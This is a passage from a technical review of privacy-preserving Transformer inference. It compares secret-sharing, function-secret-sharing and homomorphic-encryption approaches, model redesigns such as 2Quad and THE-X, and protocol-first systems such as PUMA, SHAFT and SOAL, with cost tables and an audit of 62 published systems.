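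It is hard to predict from published running times which functions suit which protocol, because the results can rarely be compared. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs among the 62 systems they reviewed and found only one pair with directly comparable results.

### Rounds, keys and levels

In CrypTen and similar systems, the main overhead is communication, both the number of rounds and the amount of data, especially for comparisons. Function secret sharing moves most of this work to a preparation phase. To test whether a hidden number x is positive, a dealer picks a random mask r and prepares a key for each of the two servers. The servers reveal x + r in one round without learning anything about x. Each server then applies its key to x + r locally, and the two results are shares of the answer. Each pair of keys works only once, so the dealer has to generate and send new keys for every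 inference, and the servers have to store them.

With homomorphic encryption (HE), the client sends an encrypted input and the model's owner computes on it without a second server. Most recent systems use a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext. A ciphertext allows only a fixed number of multiplications in a row, called levels, before the server has to refresh it by a slow procedure called bootstrapping. In *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers and has nine levels. Multiplying two ciphertexts takes 0.6 milliseconds, while bootstrapping takes 60 or 137 milliseconds, depending on the range of the numbers.

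An HE design therefore has to keep its multiplicative depth, the number of successive multiplications, low. Computing x⁸ takes three levels (x², x⁴, x⁸), and a polynomial of degree d takes about log₂ d levels. CKKS can only add and multiply, so the design also has to replace comparisons, divisions and exponentials with polynomials.

Huang and colleagues tested all three approaches on the same hardware with 128-token inputs. The table gives the time in seconds for one input.

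| Model and network | CrypTen (optimised) | Function secret sharing, keys ready | Function secret sharing, including keys | HE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, slow WAN | 33 | 6.0 | 12 | 4.0 |
| BERT-base, slow WAN | 243 | 47 | 301 | 149 |
| BERT-base, LAN | 9.1 | 2.3 | 24 | 149 |

(The CrypTen times include preparation. The HE times for BERT-base are partly estimates, because its largest layer did not fit on the GPU.)

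HE is the fastest option for the two-layer BERT-tiny on a slow network and by far the slowest for BERT-base on a LAN. The HE version replaces the maximum in softmax with a constant, since finding the true maximum would take too many refreshes. Most HE systems change the model. *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 CKKS systems, the largest of which runs models with 8 billion parameters. It estimates that only a fifth of implementations run a standard model unmodified on a fully encrypted prompt.

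### GELU, ReLU and LayerNorm

According to Das and colleagues, GELU requires the most communication under MPC. They find that under HE it is only a shallow polynomial, and LayerNorm's inverse square root has the greatest depth. A low-degree polynomial can follow GELU closely over a limited range because GELU is smooth. Under secret sharing, an accurate GELU usually also needs comparisons, as in *SecFormer*.

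ReLU, by contrast, suits MPC better than HE. It takes a single comparison under MPC, but HE needs a polynomial approximation, and polynomials have difficulty reproducing ReLU's sharp corner at zero. Rho and colleagues chain three polynomials of degrees 15, 15 and 27, which take 4, 4 and 5 levels. Replacing GELU with ReLU, the best tradeoff in the *AERO* tests, could therefore make a model slower under HE.

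For LayerNorm, Rho and colleagues use a polynomial of degree 127 followed by three Newton steps, which together take about 13 levels. But a deeper computation doesn't necessarily take longer to run. One layer of their model with ordinary softmax takes 20.9 seconds, of which softmax takes 9.0, refreshing 5.7, ReLU 1.4 and LayerNorm only 0.5. LayerNorm computes one inverse square root per token, while softmax has to process 196,608 scores. The half second probably understates the time LayerNorm adds, because the refreshes its depth requires are counted separately.

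### 2ReLU and 2Quad with cheap and expensive comparisons

In this hypothetical example, two versions of BERT-base, one with 2ReLU and one with 2Quad, each process an input of 128 tokens. Each version has 12 layers with 12 heads per layer, which together produce about 2.36 million attention scores. The network carries 70 megabytes per second, and each round takes 70 milliseconds.

By CrypTen's figures, 2ReLU needs 44 rounds per layer and 2Quad needs 37. A ReLU, which takes a comparison and a multiplication, exchanges 3,712 bits per score, while a square exchanges 128. If another protocol could compare two numbers in one round with 128 bits, and its other operations took the same rounds and bits as CrypTen's, 2ReLU would need 38 rounds per layer and 384 bits per score.

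| Version | Rounds in 12 layers | Data for ReLU or square | Network time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2ReLU, expensive comparisons | 528 | 1,095 MB | 52.6 s |
| 2Quad, expensive comparisons | 444 | 38 MB | 31.6 s |
| 2ReLU, cheap comparisons | 456 | 113 MB | 33.5 s |
| 2Quad, cheap comparisons | 444 | 38 MB | 31.6 s |

(The times leave out the data for the division, which is the same in every row.)

When comparisons are slow, 2Quad saves 21 seconds, which might justify its lower accuracy. It saves less than two seconds when they are fast, so an owner would do better to choose the more accurate 2ReLU. Function secret sharing comes close to the fast case once the keys have been distributed. The division accounts for 432 of the rounds in every row, so on this network a replacement without a division would save far more time than either 2Quad or 2ReLU.

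Comparisons are especially slow under HE. Squaring the scores, which fill 72 ciphertexts, takes one level and about 0.04 seconds. A ReLU by Rho and colleagues' method takes at least 13 levels, more than the nine available, so every ciphertext must be refreshed at least once. The refreshes alone add 4 to 10 seconds on one GPU.

### THE-X: the client computes every ReLU

*THE-X* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2022), an early HE design, nevertheless uses ReLU throughout. It avoids computing ReLU under encryption by sending the encrypted numbers back to the client, which decrypts them, applies ReLU, encrypts the results and returns them. ReLU then adds little overhead apart from the communication.

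THE-X makes three replacements:

- ReLU replaces GELU.
- For softmax, each score xᵢ is multiplied by T(Σⱼ ReLU((xⱼ/2 + 1)³)), where T is a small network trained to imitate a reciprocal.
- LayerNorm becomes x·γ + β, with trained constants γ and β and no mean or variance.

The softmax replacement gives negative scores negative weights, so the usual practice of masking tokens with minus infinity fails here, as it does with 2Quad. Chen and colleagues recommend a mask value between −2 and −5 instead.

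Chen and colleagues tested the design on BERT-tiny, where the average score on seven GLUE tasks fell by 1.5 points. Changing LayerNorm caused 1.1 points of the loss and changing softmax only 0.1. The sentence-similarity task again lost the most, at 4.4 points. BERT-tiny is a weak test of accuracy, since it has only two layers and was too small for CoLA, which they left out.

The more serious privacy problem is that the client sees the input of every ReLU, although the server never sees the user's text. Hao, Li and colleagues (2022) point this out in *Iron*, which keeps all such values in shares. A client who sees the inputs and outputs of a matrix product can work out the matrix from enough examples. THE-X doesn't expose every product so directly, but it reveals far more about the weights than a final label does. It suits an owner who wants to protect users and doesn't mind if they learn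 about the model. Without the client's help, THE-X would need the long polynomials described above to compute its ReLUs.

### A hybrid without a dealer

Liu and Liu (2023), in *LLMs Can Understand Encrypted Prompt*, object to THE-X for the same reason. They also object to MPCFormer's trusted dealer because, they argue, nobody yet knows how to design and certify one. Their system involves only the client and the model's owner. It computes matrix products with homomorphic encryption and everything else on shares, using oblivious transfer in place of a dealer's random numbers.

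When this system runs BERT-tiny, GELU accounts for 56% of the data exchanged and softmax for 29%, although softmax takes longer (6.0 seconds, compared with 3.7 for GELU). Liu and Liu replace GELU with ReLU, softmax with 2ReLU, and LayerNorm with a version that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. ReLU is a natural choice because their underlying software already has an efficient protocol for it, and no step has to stay within a limited number of levels.

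The model is changed one block at a time, from the last block to the first, and fine-tuned after each change. If accuracy falls by more than two points, the change is undone. The numbers have only 41 bits, so training also penalises hidden states above a limit, which is lowered from 32 to 16 as more functions are replaced.

For RoBERTa-base, the costs fell as follows:

| Functions replaced so far | Time | Data |
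|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 s | 9.5 GB |
| GELU | 59.2 s | 3.6 GB |
| GELU and softmax | 35.5 s | 1.7 GB |
| GELU, softmax and both LayerNorms | 35.0 s | 1.1 GB |

(Liu and Liu describe these as figures for a single layer, but the ones they give for BERT-tiny in the same table match their total for the model.)

All the GELUs and softmaxes in the three tested models could be removed within the two-point limit, but only some of the LayerNorms in the larger models could. BERT-medium failed to converge when the LayerNorms in its first two layers were changed. Removing LayerNorm saves almost no time in this system, so a model owner loses little by keeping it. An HE system would benefit more from removing it, but most of THE-X's accuracy loss also came from changing LayerNorm.

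### Attention without a division

Rho and colleagues designed their model for a user who wants to fine-tune it on private data as well as run it. The server holds the pretrained weights unencrypted, while the user's data and everything the model learns from them stay encrypted. Multiplying two encrypted matrices takes 1.26 seconds, compared with 0.28 seconds when one is unencrypted. Ordinary fine-tuning would leave every weight matrix encrypted, so they use LoRA, which limits the encrypted part to thin matrices with two columns or rows. LoRA also reduces the number of ciphertexts that hold trained weights from 368 to 15, and the time to update the weights from 253 seconds per step to 10.

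The second change replaces softmax with a Gaussian kernel. The weight between a query q and a key k is

exp(−|q − k|² / (2√n)),

where n is the length of the vectors. The exponent is never positive, so the exponential can't overflow and there is no need for a maximum. There is no division by the total either. Expanding the square shows how the kernel relates to softmax:

exp(−|q − k|² / (2√n)) = exp(q·k/√n) · exp(−|q|² / (2√n)) · exp(−|k|² / (2√n)).

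The first factor is the exponential from softmax. If all keys have the same length, each query's weights have the same proportions as in softmax but do not add up to one.

In a two-layer model with BERT-base's vector length, LoRA reduces inference time from 61.8 to 42.4 seconds, and the kernel reduces it further to 26.5. A fine-tuning step becomes 6.9 times faster. When all the weights are trained without encryption, the average score on six GLUE tasks is 70.7 with softmax and 71.0 with the kernel. Using LoRA lowers it to 67.7, and training under encryption to 66.2. The kernel itself therefore doesn't seem to lower the score, at least in a model this small, which scores only 27 on CoLA even with softmax.

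This HE redesign might also work well under MPC. The exponential takes 14 squarings, so by CrypTen's figures the kernel would need about 15 rounds, compared with 93 for softmax over 128 tokens and 37 for 2Quad. It would exchange 14 times as much data per score as 2Quad's square, which matters more on a low-bandwidth network. Precision would also be a problem, because the method divides the exponent by 2¹⁴. With CrypTen's 16 fractional bits, this rounds the exponent to the nearest quarter, which can change a weight by about 13%. A CrypTen version would need fewer squarings or more fractional bits.

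*Felid* (2026) continues this work on encrypted fine-tuning and adds the Epanechnikov kernel, which also avoids the exponential because it is quadratic in the distance between query and key. *Power-Softmax* (2024), the variant of 2Quad that replaces the exponential with even powers, was also designed for HE. With 1,024 tokens on the 70-million-parameter Pythia, it ran 9.7 and 20 times faster than two HE methods that approximate the ordinary softmax. It is faster because even powers take less computation than approximating the exponential, since the slower of those two methods has a multiplicative depth of 48.

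### Reducing every function to truncation

New models keep introducing activation functions, and each function needs a new protocol or replacement. In *TruncFormer*, Yubeaton, Mo and colleagues (2024) try to avoid this by computing everything with additions, multiplications and truncations. Smooth functions such as softmax, GELU and LayerNorm can all be approximated by repeated multiplication, as in CrypTen, which leaves truncation as the only operation to optimise.

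Like LRD-MPC, TruncFormer skips truncations, but it does so throughout the model and truncates only when a number might otherwise become too large. With 13-bit inputs and 64-bit arithmetic, a product of two numbers has up to 26 bits, a product of three up to 39 and a product of four up to 52. A fifth factor could bring it to 65, so the product has to be truncated first. TruncFormer uses the model's structure to determine in advance where to truncate, which requires no input data or retraining.

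Yubeaton and colleagues estimated running times for Llama-7B and Gemma-2B under a protocol that computes truncations with garbled circuits, a technique for evaluating logic circuits on hidden bits. They timed individual operations and multiplied by how often each occurs, because full runs would have taken too long. Truncation accounted for 91 to 99.6% of the time in the five tests they give figures for. TruncFormer's truncation time ranged from 1% more to 48% less than that of their own version of PUMA's functions, and accuracy barely changed on most tests. The largest gain was on long inputs with one output token, where softmax dominates.

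Truncation is not the main bottleneck in every protocol. In two-party CrypTen it needs no messages, while each multiplication in the long chains would still take a round. Under HE, each multiplication would use up a level. Even in the original setting, doubling the arithmetic to 128 bits didn't help much, because each truncation took almost twice as long. TruncFormer makes it easier to support new functions, but its speed depends on the underlying protocol.

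### Counting money, energy and memory

Most redesigns aim for a short running time, but the study by Huang and colleagues shows that other goals, such as low cost, can favour different protocols and therefore different functions. Its timings on slow and fast networks imply that one BERT-base inference sends about 4 GB in CrypTen and about 18 GB, mostly keys, with function secret sharing. At $0.02 per gigabyte, the price the study uses for the fastest links, sending the data would cost about 8 and 37 cents. HE sends very little data, but 149 seconds on a GPU machine at $0.001 per second costs about 15 cents. Function secret sharing is the fastest option once the keys are ready, but it can easily be the most expensive.

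An owner who pays by the gigabyte has a stronger reason to avoid comparisons than one who only wants a quick answer. In the example above, if bandwidth were unlimited, 2Quad would save only 16% of 2ReLU's network time in CrypTen but would still send 29 times less data for that step. The same applies to function secret sharing, where a ReLU adds little waiting time but needs a fresh key for every score.

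CrypTen used the least energy in these tests. Homomorphic encryption used the most, except on the slowest network, where function secret sharing used more. With small models, processors waiting for messages used up to almost half of CrypTen's energy. Removing a division or a maximum would save some of that energy even if it hardly changed the amount of data sent.

The priorities change again when memory is the constraint. The keys for one BERT-base inference take up about 17 GB, so preparing for 1,000 requests would take 17 TB. Reading the keys from a slow disk reduced throughput to 12% of its normal level. Fewer comparisons would also reduce key storage. Under HE, the largest layer of BERT-base would need about 112 GB of GPU memory. The operation that didn't fit was a matrix product in the feed-forward layer, so a smaller feed-forward layer would solve the problem, but replacing softmax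 or GELU wouldn't.

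## How does redesign compare with better protocols for the unchanged model?

The protocol-first systems PUMA, SHAFT and SOAL run existing models without retraining. In 2022, Li and colleagues measured MPCFormer's fivefold speed-up against CrypTen's own functions, which were slow, and inaccurate outside a narrow range. Protocols have improved a lot since then, so redesign now has a smaller advantage.

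### PUMA: fitting the functions in pieces

PUMA appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in a journal in 2025. It splits numbers among three servers the way PrivFormer does and assumes that all three follow the protocol. PUMA loads a trained model directly from the Hugging Face library and replaces the slow functions with its own routines.

For GELU, it uses a different formula in each of four ranges:

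- 0 when x is below −4
- −0.0110x³ − 0.1181x² − 0.4223x − 0.5054 from −4 to −1.95
- 0.0018x⁶ − 0.0377x⁴ + 0.3603x² + 0.5x + 0.0085 from −1.95 to 3
- x when x is above 3

A single polynomial between −4 and 3 gave too much error, so PUMA splits that range at −1.95 and uses two. The servers compare x with −4, −1.95 and 3, then use the hidden results to select the right piece. They evaluate both polynomials for every input, because skipping one would reveal which range x is in. The mean error is below 0.003. At x = −3, PUMA's value is within 0.001 of the true GELU value of −0.004, while MPCFormer's Quad gives 0.875.

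PUMA's softmax still finds the maximum and subtracts it, so the exponential only handles negative numbers. When x is below −14, e^x is smaller than the smallest fraction PUMA can represent, and the servers set it to zero. Above that, they compute (1 + x/32)^32, which takes five squarings instead of CrypTen's eight and gives 0.362 for e⁻¹, whose true value is 0.368. They then compute one reciprocal for each row of scores and multiply every exponential by it, instead of doing a separate division for each score. Compared with the default functions of SecretFlow, the framework on which PUMA runs, these changes cut the data exchanged for softmax by 76% and its running time by 66%. The new GELU cut data by 20% and time by 24%.

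PUMA measured accuracy under MPC on 100 random examples per dataset. On three GLUE tasks, the scores of BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-base stayed within 0.011 of the original on a scale up to 1, or about one example in a hundred. GPT-2's perplexity changed by no more than 0.02. The speech-recognition model Whisper did worse, making about five more errors per hundred words. PUMA also ran LLaMA-7B, a model about 60 times the size of BERT-base. Its perplexity on 50 short passages was 14.53, compared with 14.59 without encryption. Producing one token from an eight-token prompt took about 200 seconds on a 20-gigabit network.

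PUMA took 33 to 53% less time than CrypTen on a LAN and about 17% less on a WAN. Much of this gain probably comes from PUMA's three-server protocols rather than its formulas, because a version of PUMA rebuilt inside CrypTen was only 2% faster than CrypTen itself in the *SecFormer* tests.

### SHAFT: softmax without a maximum

PUMA still needs more rounds for longer inputs, because its search for the maximum takes more rounds. Kei and Chow's SHAFT computes softmax without that search, and without exponentials or division. It runs on two servers and uses CrypTen's software.

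Suppose the servers multiply all the scores by a number s that rises from 0 to 1. At s = 0, softmax gives every token the same weight, and at s = 1 it gives the weights the model needs. In between, each weight yᵢ changes at the rate yᵢ(xᵢ − x̄), where x̄ is the average score under the current weights. This is a differential equation, and the servers can follow it in t small steps. They start with every weight at 1/n and repeat

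yᵢ ← yᵢ + yᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)/t, where x̄ = x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ.

A token with an above-average score gains weight at each step, and a token with a below-average score loses weight. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and t = 16, the first step moves the weights from 0.333 each to 0.354, 0.333 and 0.313. After 16 steps they are 0.666, 0.248 and 0.087, while the exact softmax weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Each step needs two multiplications in a row, so 16 steps take 32 rounds.

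The method is unreliable if the highest and lowest scores differ by more than t, because a step can then push a weight below zero. Attention scores have no fixed limits, and Kei and Chow estimate that the plain method would need 128 or 256 steps in a Transformer. They first clip every score to between −4 and 12, which takes nine rounds and makes 16 steps sufficient. The full softmax takes 41 rounds for any input length. In their tests with 128 scores, CrypTen's softmax took 116 rounds and 0.37 seconds, and SHAFT's took 0.14 seconds. But SHAFT exchanged 31% more data because every step multiplies every score.

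Clipping can also change the softmax output. Softmax turns scores of 20 and 14 into weights of 0.998 and 0.002, but SHAFT clips both scores to 12 and gives them equal weight. Kei and Chow chose an uneven range, from −4 to 12, because errors in large scores matter most. Masked tokens may also be a problem, as they are under 2Quad, because clipping raises their very negative scores to −4. The servers could set the masked tokens' weights to zero separately, but the published protocol doesn't include this step.

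### SHAFT's GELU and embedding lookup

SHAFT computes GELU as ReLU(x) plus a correction, which is the same for x and −x and almost zero when |x| > 4. Between −4 and 4, SHAFT approximates the correction with eight sine waves, which the servers compute in one round with the masking trick that *SecFormer* uses. At x = 1, ReLU gives 1 and the sine waves give −0.157, so the result is 0.843, while the exact GELU value is 0.841.

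SHAFT avoids *SecFormer*'s final multiplication by x/2, which magnifies the error. Its largest error is 0.0046, about a quarter of *SecFormer*'s. It saves only about 10% of the time and 6% of the data, because both protocols need two comparisons, which account for most of the data.

Kei and Chow also speed up the first step of the embedding lookup, in which the servers turn a hidden token number into a vector with a single 1. PUMA compares the hidden number with every entry in the vocabulary, which takes 30,522 tests per token for BERT. In SHAFT, a dealer supplies shares of a random number r and of a vector with its 1 in position r. The servers reveal the difference between the token number and r, then rotate their shares of the vector by that amount. If the token number is 5 and r is 3, they learn only the difference, 2, and rotating by 2 moves the 1 from position 3 to position 5. The servers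 must still multiply the resulting vector by the whole embedding table.

Kei and Chow tested accuracy under MPC on the full validation sets of three GLUE tasks. The table shows how many points SHAFT and the redesigned BERT-base models each lost relative to their own original models.

| Task | Quad + 2Quad, distilled | GELU + 2Quad, distilled | SHAFT, no retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
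| SST-2 | 1.1 | – | 0.5 |
| CoLA | 5.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

SHAFT clearly loses less accuracy than MPCFormer's full redesign. It does about as well as a network that keeps GELU and is trained to work with 2Quad, so accuracy alone is little reason to prefer SHAFT on these tasks. Its main benefit to the model owner is avoiding distillation, which needs training data that isn't always available, as Kei and Chow point out.

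### SOAL: making the inputs predictable

Protocols for nonlinear functions are slow partly because they have to work for a very wide range of inputs. In Llama2-7B, inputs to the normalisation layers range from about 0.00001 to 1,000. Most of them lie close together, and a few outliers account for most of that range. *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference* (Zhao and Fang, 2026) presents SOAL, a system that makes these outliers appear in known places so that faster protocols can handle the other values.

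The outliers in Llama2-7B occur where certain tokens first appear in the text, such as a full stop, a line break or the marker for the beginning of a text. SOAL puts these tokens in front of every prompt, so later full stops and line breaks no longer produce outliers. Because of causal masking, the owner can compute the keys and values for the added tokens once and reuse them for every prompt. Llama2-7B needs eight added tokens and GPT-2 needs four.

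The owner finds them by running the model on ordinary text and recording the largest value each token produces. The owner then adds a token to the prefix if its value is more than eight times the median for all tokens. This takes a few minutes and doesn't change any weights.

With the outliers out of the way, SOAL speeds up each function differently:

- **Normalisation.** Llama2-7B uses RMSNorm, a version of LayerNorm that doesn't subtract the mean. SOAL multiplies the inputs of each layer by a secret constant that brings them close to 1, and the division later cancels it. A cubic polynomial then gives a good first guess for the inverse square root, and two Newton steps are enough. CrypTen needed 11 for the same inputs.
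- **Activation.** SiLU, Llama2-7B's counterpart to GELU, contains an exponential. SOAL writes it as a power of 2 and splits the exponent into a whole number and a fraction. A small lookup table handles the whole number. For the fraction, each server raises 2 to the power of its own share, and one multiplication combines the results. If the shares are 0.3 and 0.4, the servers compute 1.231 and 1.320, whose product is 2^0.7, or about 1.62.
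- **Softmax.** The number subtracted from the scores doesn't have to be the exact maximum, as long as it is close. With the prefix in place, over 90% of the maxima lie in one of four positions: the beginning-of-text marker, the first token of the row, and its last two tokens. SOAL takes the largest of these four scores. For 512 tokens, this replaces 511 comparisons per row with three.

The other maxima were close to SOAL's substitute in the data that Zhao and Fang collected, but nothing guarantees this for every prompt. If a task makes a token attend very strongly to one distant word, the exponential could fall outside the range that SOAL's protocol covers. Testing whether the model can find a particular detail in long documents would show whether this happens in practice.

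The table gives running times for a 512-token prompt and one output token, on two A100 GPUs with a 10-gigabyte-per-second connection.

| Seconds | GPT-2: CrypTen | GPT-2: SOAL | Llama2-7B: CrypTen | Llama2-7B: SOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 30.8 | 6.8 | 200.0 | 26.6 |
| Normalisation | 3.1 | 3.0 | 27.9 | 14.9 |
| Activation | 10.9 | 9.2 | 87.3 | 37.1 |
| Everything else | 4.1 | 4.3 | 113.8 | 115.0 |
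| Total | 48.9 | 23.3 | 429.0 | 193.6 |
| Data exchanged | 77 GB | 25 GB | 702 GB | 261 GB |

Zhao and Fang claim to make softmax more than five times faster. Softmax is 7.5 times faster for Llama2-7B and 6.1 times for Mixtral 8x7B, but only 4.5 times faster for GPT-2. The whole model runs 2.2 times faster for Llama2-7B, 2.1 times for GPT-2 and 1.7 times for Mixtral. SOAL also works with SIGMA, a system based on function secret sharing. With 1,024 tokens, it cut GPT-2's running time on SIGMA from 25.1 to 18.5 seconds and the size of the keys for each run from 256 to 165 GB.

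Llama2-7B's accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks changed by at most 0.6 points, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.55 to 5.58. GPT-2's perplexity on the same text rose by 3.4%, from 36.25 to 37.50. Replacing GELU with ReLU in the *AERO* experiments raised GPT-2's perplexity by just under 3%, though on different text and after training from scratch. Keeping the original weights therefore doesn't ensure a smaller loss of quality than a mild redesign. SOAL works only for decoders, since Zhao and Fang did not find the same outlier patterns in BERT.

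### Redesigned and unchanged models on the same machines

Redesign was faster than the protocols of 2023. PUMA's developers ran MPCFormer on their own servers and found that it took less time and exchanged less data than PUMA on BERT-base and GPT-2. In the *SecFormer* tests with 512 tokens, MPCFormer was almost four times as fast as a rebuilt version of PUMA.

In the most recent comparison, Zhao and Fang ran MPCFormer, SecFormer and SOAL on the same machines, using GPT-2 and prompts of different lengths. SOAL's speed-up was similar to SecFormer's, and on longer prompts SOAL was faster than MPCFormer. An unchanged model can therefore match a redesigned one in speed, at least on a very fast network.

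The amount of data that softmax exchanges helps explain this result. With 512 tokens, SOAL's softmax exchanges 4.5 GB in GPT-2, and by CrypTen's figures 2Quad would exchange about 1.8 GB. The 2.7 GB difference takes well under a second to send at 10 gigabytes per second, but almost a minute at 400 megabits per second.

Zhao and Fang replaced CrypTen's truncation protocol in all the systems they timed because they consider it insecure. Kei and Chow, however, regard the two-party version as secure. If Kei and Chow are right, the replacement added unnecessary work to the baselines, and using the original protocol could change the ratios between the systems' running times.

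In *SoK: Private Transformer-Based Model Inference*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison. They checked whether they could reproduce earlier systems, reran representative ones under standardised conditions, and used the results to write guidelines for different deployments.

### A unit of bandwidth that changes the result

Most comparisons instead take a competing system's running time from its paper. Kei and Chow do this for BumbleBee, the system used in the *AERO* tests. They report that BERT-base takes 28.6 seconds in SHAFT and 153 seconds in BumbleBee on a LAN, which makes SHAFT 5.3 times as fast. Their results table lists the LAN's bandwidth as one gigabit per second.

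SHAFT exchanges 10.46 GB in this run. Sending that much data at one gigabit per second takes 84 seconds, nearly three times the reported time for the whole run. The reported time is consistent with one gigabyte per second, the bandwidth given in the paper's main text. If BumbleBee's time comes from a gigabit connection, SHAFT had eight times the bandwidth. On a gigabit connection, SHAFT would take at least 91 seconds, or 175 seconds by Kei and Chow's formula, which counts the data once for each party. SHAFT would then be at most 1.7 times as fast as BumbleBee, and might be slower.

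The comparison with SIGMA avoids this problem because Kei and Chow estimated both times from the same bandwidth. SHAFT takes 28.6 seconds for BERT-base and SIGMA takes 38.4, and their times for GPT-2 are nearly equal. These figures include the time to deliver SIGMA's keys, so SIGMA looks much faster in studies that assume the keys are already in place.

### An audit of 62 systems

Das and colleagues set out to measure how common such mismatches are. For each of 62 papers from 2022 to 2026, they recorded the model, the security assumptions, the accuracy of the functions and the way the paper measured its costs. They then compared every pair of systems on eight points:

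1. what the system keeps private;
2. the type of adversary and the number of parties;
3. the model and its task;
4. how closely the system follows the original model;
5. which phases the running time includes;
6. whether the cost is spread over a batch of inputs;
7. the network;
8. whether the paper reports enough to judge.

Two systems count as directly comparable only if they match on all eight points. Any conflict rules a pair out, and a pair with no conflict but missing information is undecided. Of the 1,891 pairs, 1,798 have at least one conflict, 92 are undecided and one passes. The most common conflict, found in 1,422 pairs, is over the adversary or the number of parties. In 999 pairs, many of which also have that conflict, the systems differ in how closely they follow the original model.

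Only Euston and NEXUS, both based on homomorphic encryption, can be compared, because Euston reimplements NEXUS for its own tests. Even so, the two papers differ on whether the running time should include preparation on the user's side. The comparison provides no evidence about redesigns for MPC.

The number is low partly because the test is strict. If every missing detail counted as a match, 93 pairs would pass. The categories can also be too broad. Das and colleagues class 40 of the 62 systems as approximate, a label that can cover both a close fit to GELU and a much cruder one. That is the most important difference for an owner choosing between a redesign and an accurate protocol. Al Badawi and colleagues, who reviewed only systems based on homomorphic encryption, also concluded that differences in software, hardware and accuracy make direct comparison difficult.

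### What drives the reported gains

Das and colleagues also asked why each system was faster than its baseline.

| Main reason for the reported gain | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better protocol | 22 |
| Different workload or a changed model | 17 |
| Several reasons, none dominant | 11 |
| Weaker or different security assumptions | 5 |
| Measurement of one component only | 4 |
| Different hardware or network | 3 |

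Better protocols contributed to the gain in 49 papers, but the audit counted none of these gains as purely cryptographic because its rules exclude any gain where something else also differed from the baseline. The result therefore doesn't show that the protocols are ineffective. In their softmax test, Kei and Chow came close to isolating the effect of one protocol by running old and new protocols on the same machine with the same library.

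The exact counts also call for some caution. As a check, Das and colleagues had a language model read the papers and fill in the same fields without seeing their answers. It agreed with them on the type of cryptography in 61 of 62 papers, but on the main reason for a gain in only 37. Deciding whether a gain comes mainly from the protocol or from the model therefore seems to be a matter of judgement. The finding that most papers change several things at once is more reliable than the split between 22 and 17.

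### Thirteen billion parameters and beyond

The largest model run under full cryptographic protection grew from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 to 7 billion in 2023 (PUMA) and 13 billion in 2024 (SIGMA). Das and colleagues found no larger conventional model up to July 2026. One system ran a 16.4-billion-parameter mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network, and another ran a 70-billion-parameter model with partial encryption.

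Their review doesn't include SOAL. The largest model SOAL was tested on, Mixtral 8x7B, is also a mixture of experts. It has about 47 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion for each token. SOAL took 668 seconds to process a 512-token prompt with it. Computation per token therefore still hasn't risen above the 2024 level, but the total number of protected weights has.

Das and colleagues projected what one token would take with a 70-billion-parameter model.

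| System | What the time includes | Published, 7–13 billion | Projected, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Online phase only | 23–38 s | 2 min |
| NEXUS | Whole run, averaged over a batch of 32 | 52 s | 7.6 min |
| PUMA | Whole run | 164 s | 27 min |
| BumbleBee | Whole run | 832 s | 2.3 h |

Without encryption, the same model produces a token in tens of milliseconds. SIGMA's two minutes don't include the time to deliver the new keys needed for every run, which total about 1.4 TB and would take another 20 minutes to send at 9.4 gigabits per second. NEXUS would need about four hours for a single unbatched query.

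The estimate for SIGMA has the best support. Das and colleagues fitted a curve to its times for models of different sizes, and a fit to the three smaller models predicted the time for the 13-billion-parameter model to within 7.7%. The other three estimates start from a single model and assume that time grows in proportion to the number of parameters. With an exponent of 0.8 or 1.2 instead of 1, PUMA's estimated 27 minutes would become 17 or 43. Das and colleagues also warn that such a curve can't anticipate a sudden change, such as running out of memory. They treat the results as rough magnitudes, with private inference three to five orders of magnitude slower than ordinary inference.

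None of the four systems in the table runs a redesigned model, so the projections don't show what redesign could save at this size.

### Where redesign still saves time

The case for replacing softmax is strongest on a slow network. The next table shows the estimated network time for all the softmaxes in BERT-base with 128 tokens, at 70 megabytes per second and 70 milliseconds per round. The estimates use Kei and Chow's measurements for the two accurate protocols and CrypTen's figures for 2Quad.

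| Softmax | Rounds | Data | Waiting for rounds | Sending data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrypTen | 1,392 | 3.5 GB | 97 s | 50 s |
| SHAFT | 492 | 4.6 GB | 34 s | 66 s |
| 2Quad with CrypTen's division | 444 | 0.1 GB | 31 s | 2 s |

SHAFT needs almost as few rounds as 2Quad, so with plenty of bandwidth an owner would gain little from the redesign. On this network, 2Quad would still save about 67 seconds because it exchanges much less data. *SecFormer*'s faster division would also reduce the rounds. A protocol like SOAL's, which also reduces the data exchanged, would narrow the difference, but SOAL reports tests only on decoders and a fast network.

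Changing the activation function also still helps. SHAFT's GELU exchanges about 7,500 bits per entry, mostly for its two comparisons, while a ReLU needs only one comparison and about half the data. Tests on decoders suggest that switching from GELU to ReLU reduces accuracy only slightly. Quad needs only 128 bits but reduces accuracy far more, and better protocols have made that loss harder to justify.

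Large models gain less from either change. With SOAL, Llama2-7B spends 115 of its 194 seconds outside softmax, normalisation and activation, mostly on matrix products. Even if those three functions took no time, the model would run only 1.7 times faster. Designs such as Marill, which keep part of the model out of MPC, reduce the time spent outside those functions, and an owner can combine them with an accurate softmax. For an owner with a fast network connection and a large decoder, replacing softmax alone no longer seems worth the retraining.

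## Does building the constraint into training limit flexibility too much?

A redesigned model has to be trained for its new functions, and the developers of protocol-first systems object to this. Kei and Chow write that the extra training on unencrypted data is "not always feasible or desirable". They label PrivFormer and MPCViT "restricted" because these systems handle only specialised networks and can't run an ordinary GPT-style model. Cheng and colleagues call retraining on plaintext data "often unrealistic in privacy-sensitive settings". PUMA lists retraining among the drawbacks of earlier systems and adds that new models appear too quickly to adapt each one by hand.

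The objection combines several claims:

- An owner can't use an existing trained model as it is.
- Conversion takes data and computing power that the owner may lack.
- Every task, model update and perhaps protocol needs another conversion.
- The owner has to choose the cryptography before training.
- The converted model may behave differently on inputs that the benchmarks don't cover.

### Existing models and "restricted" systems

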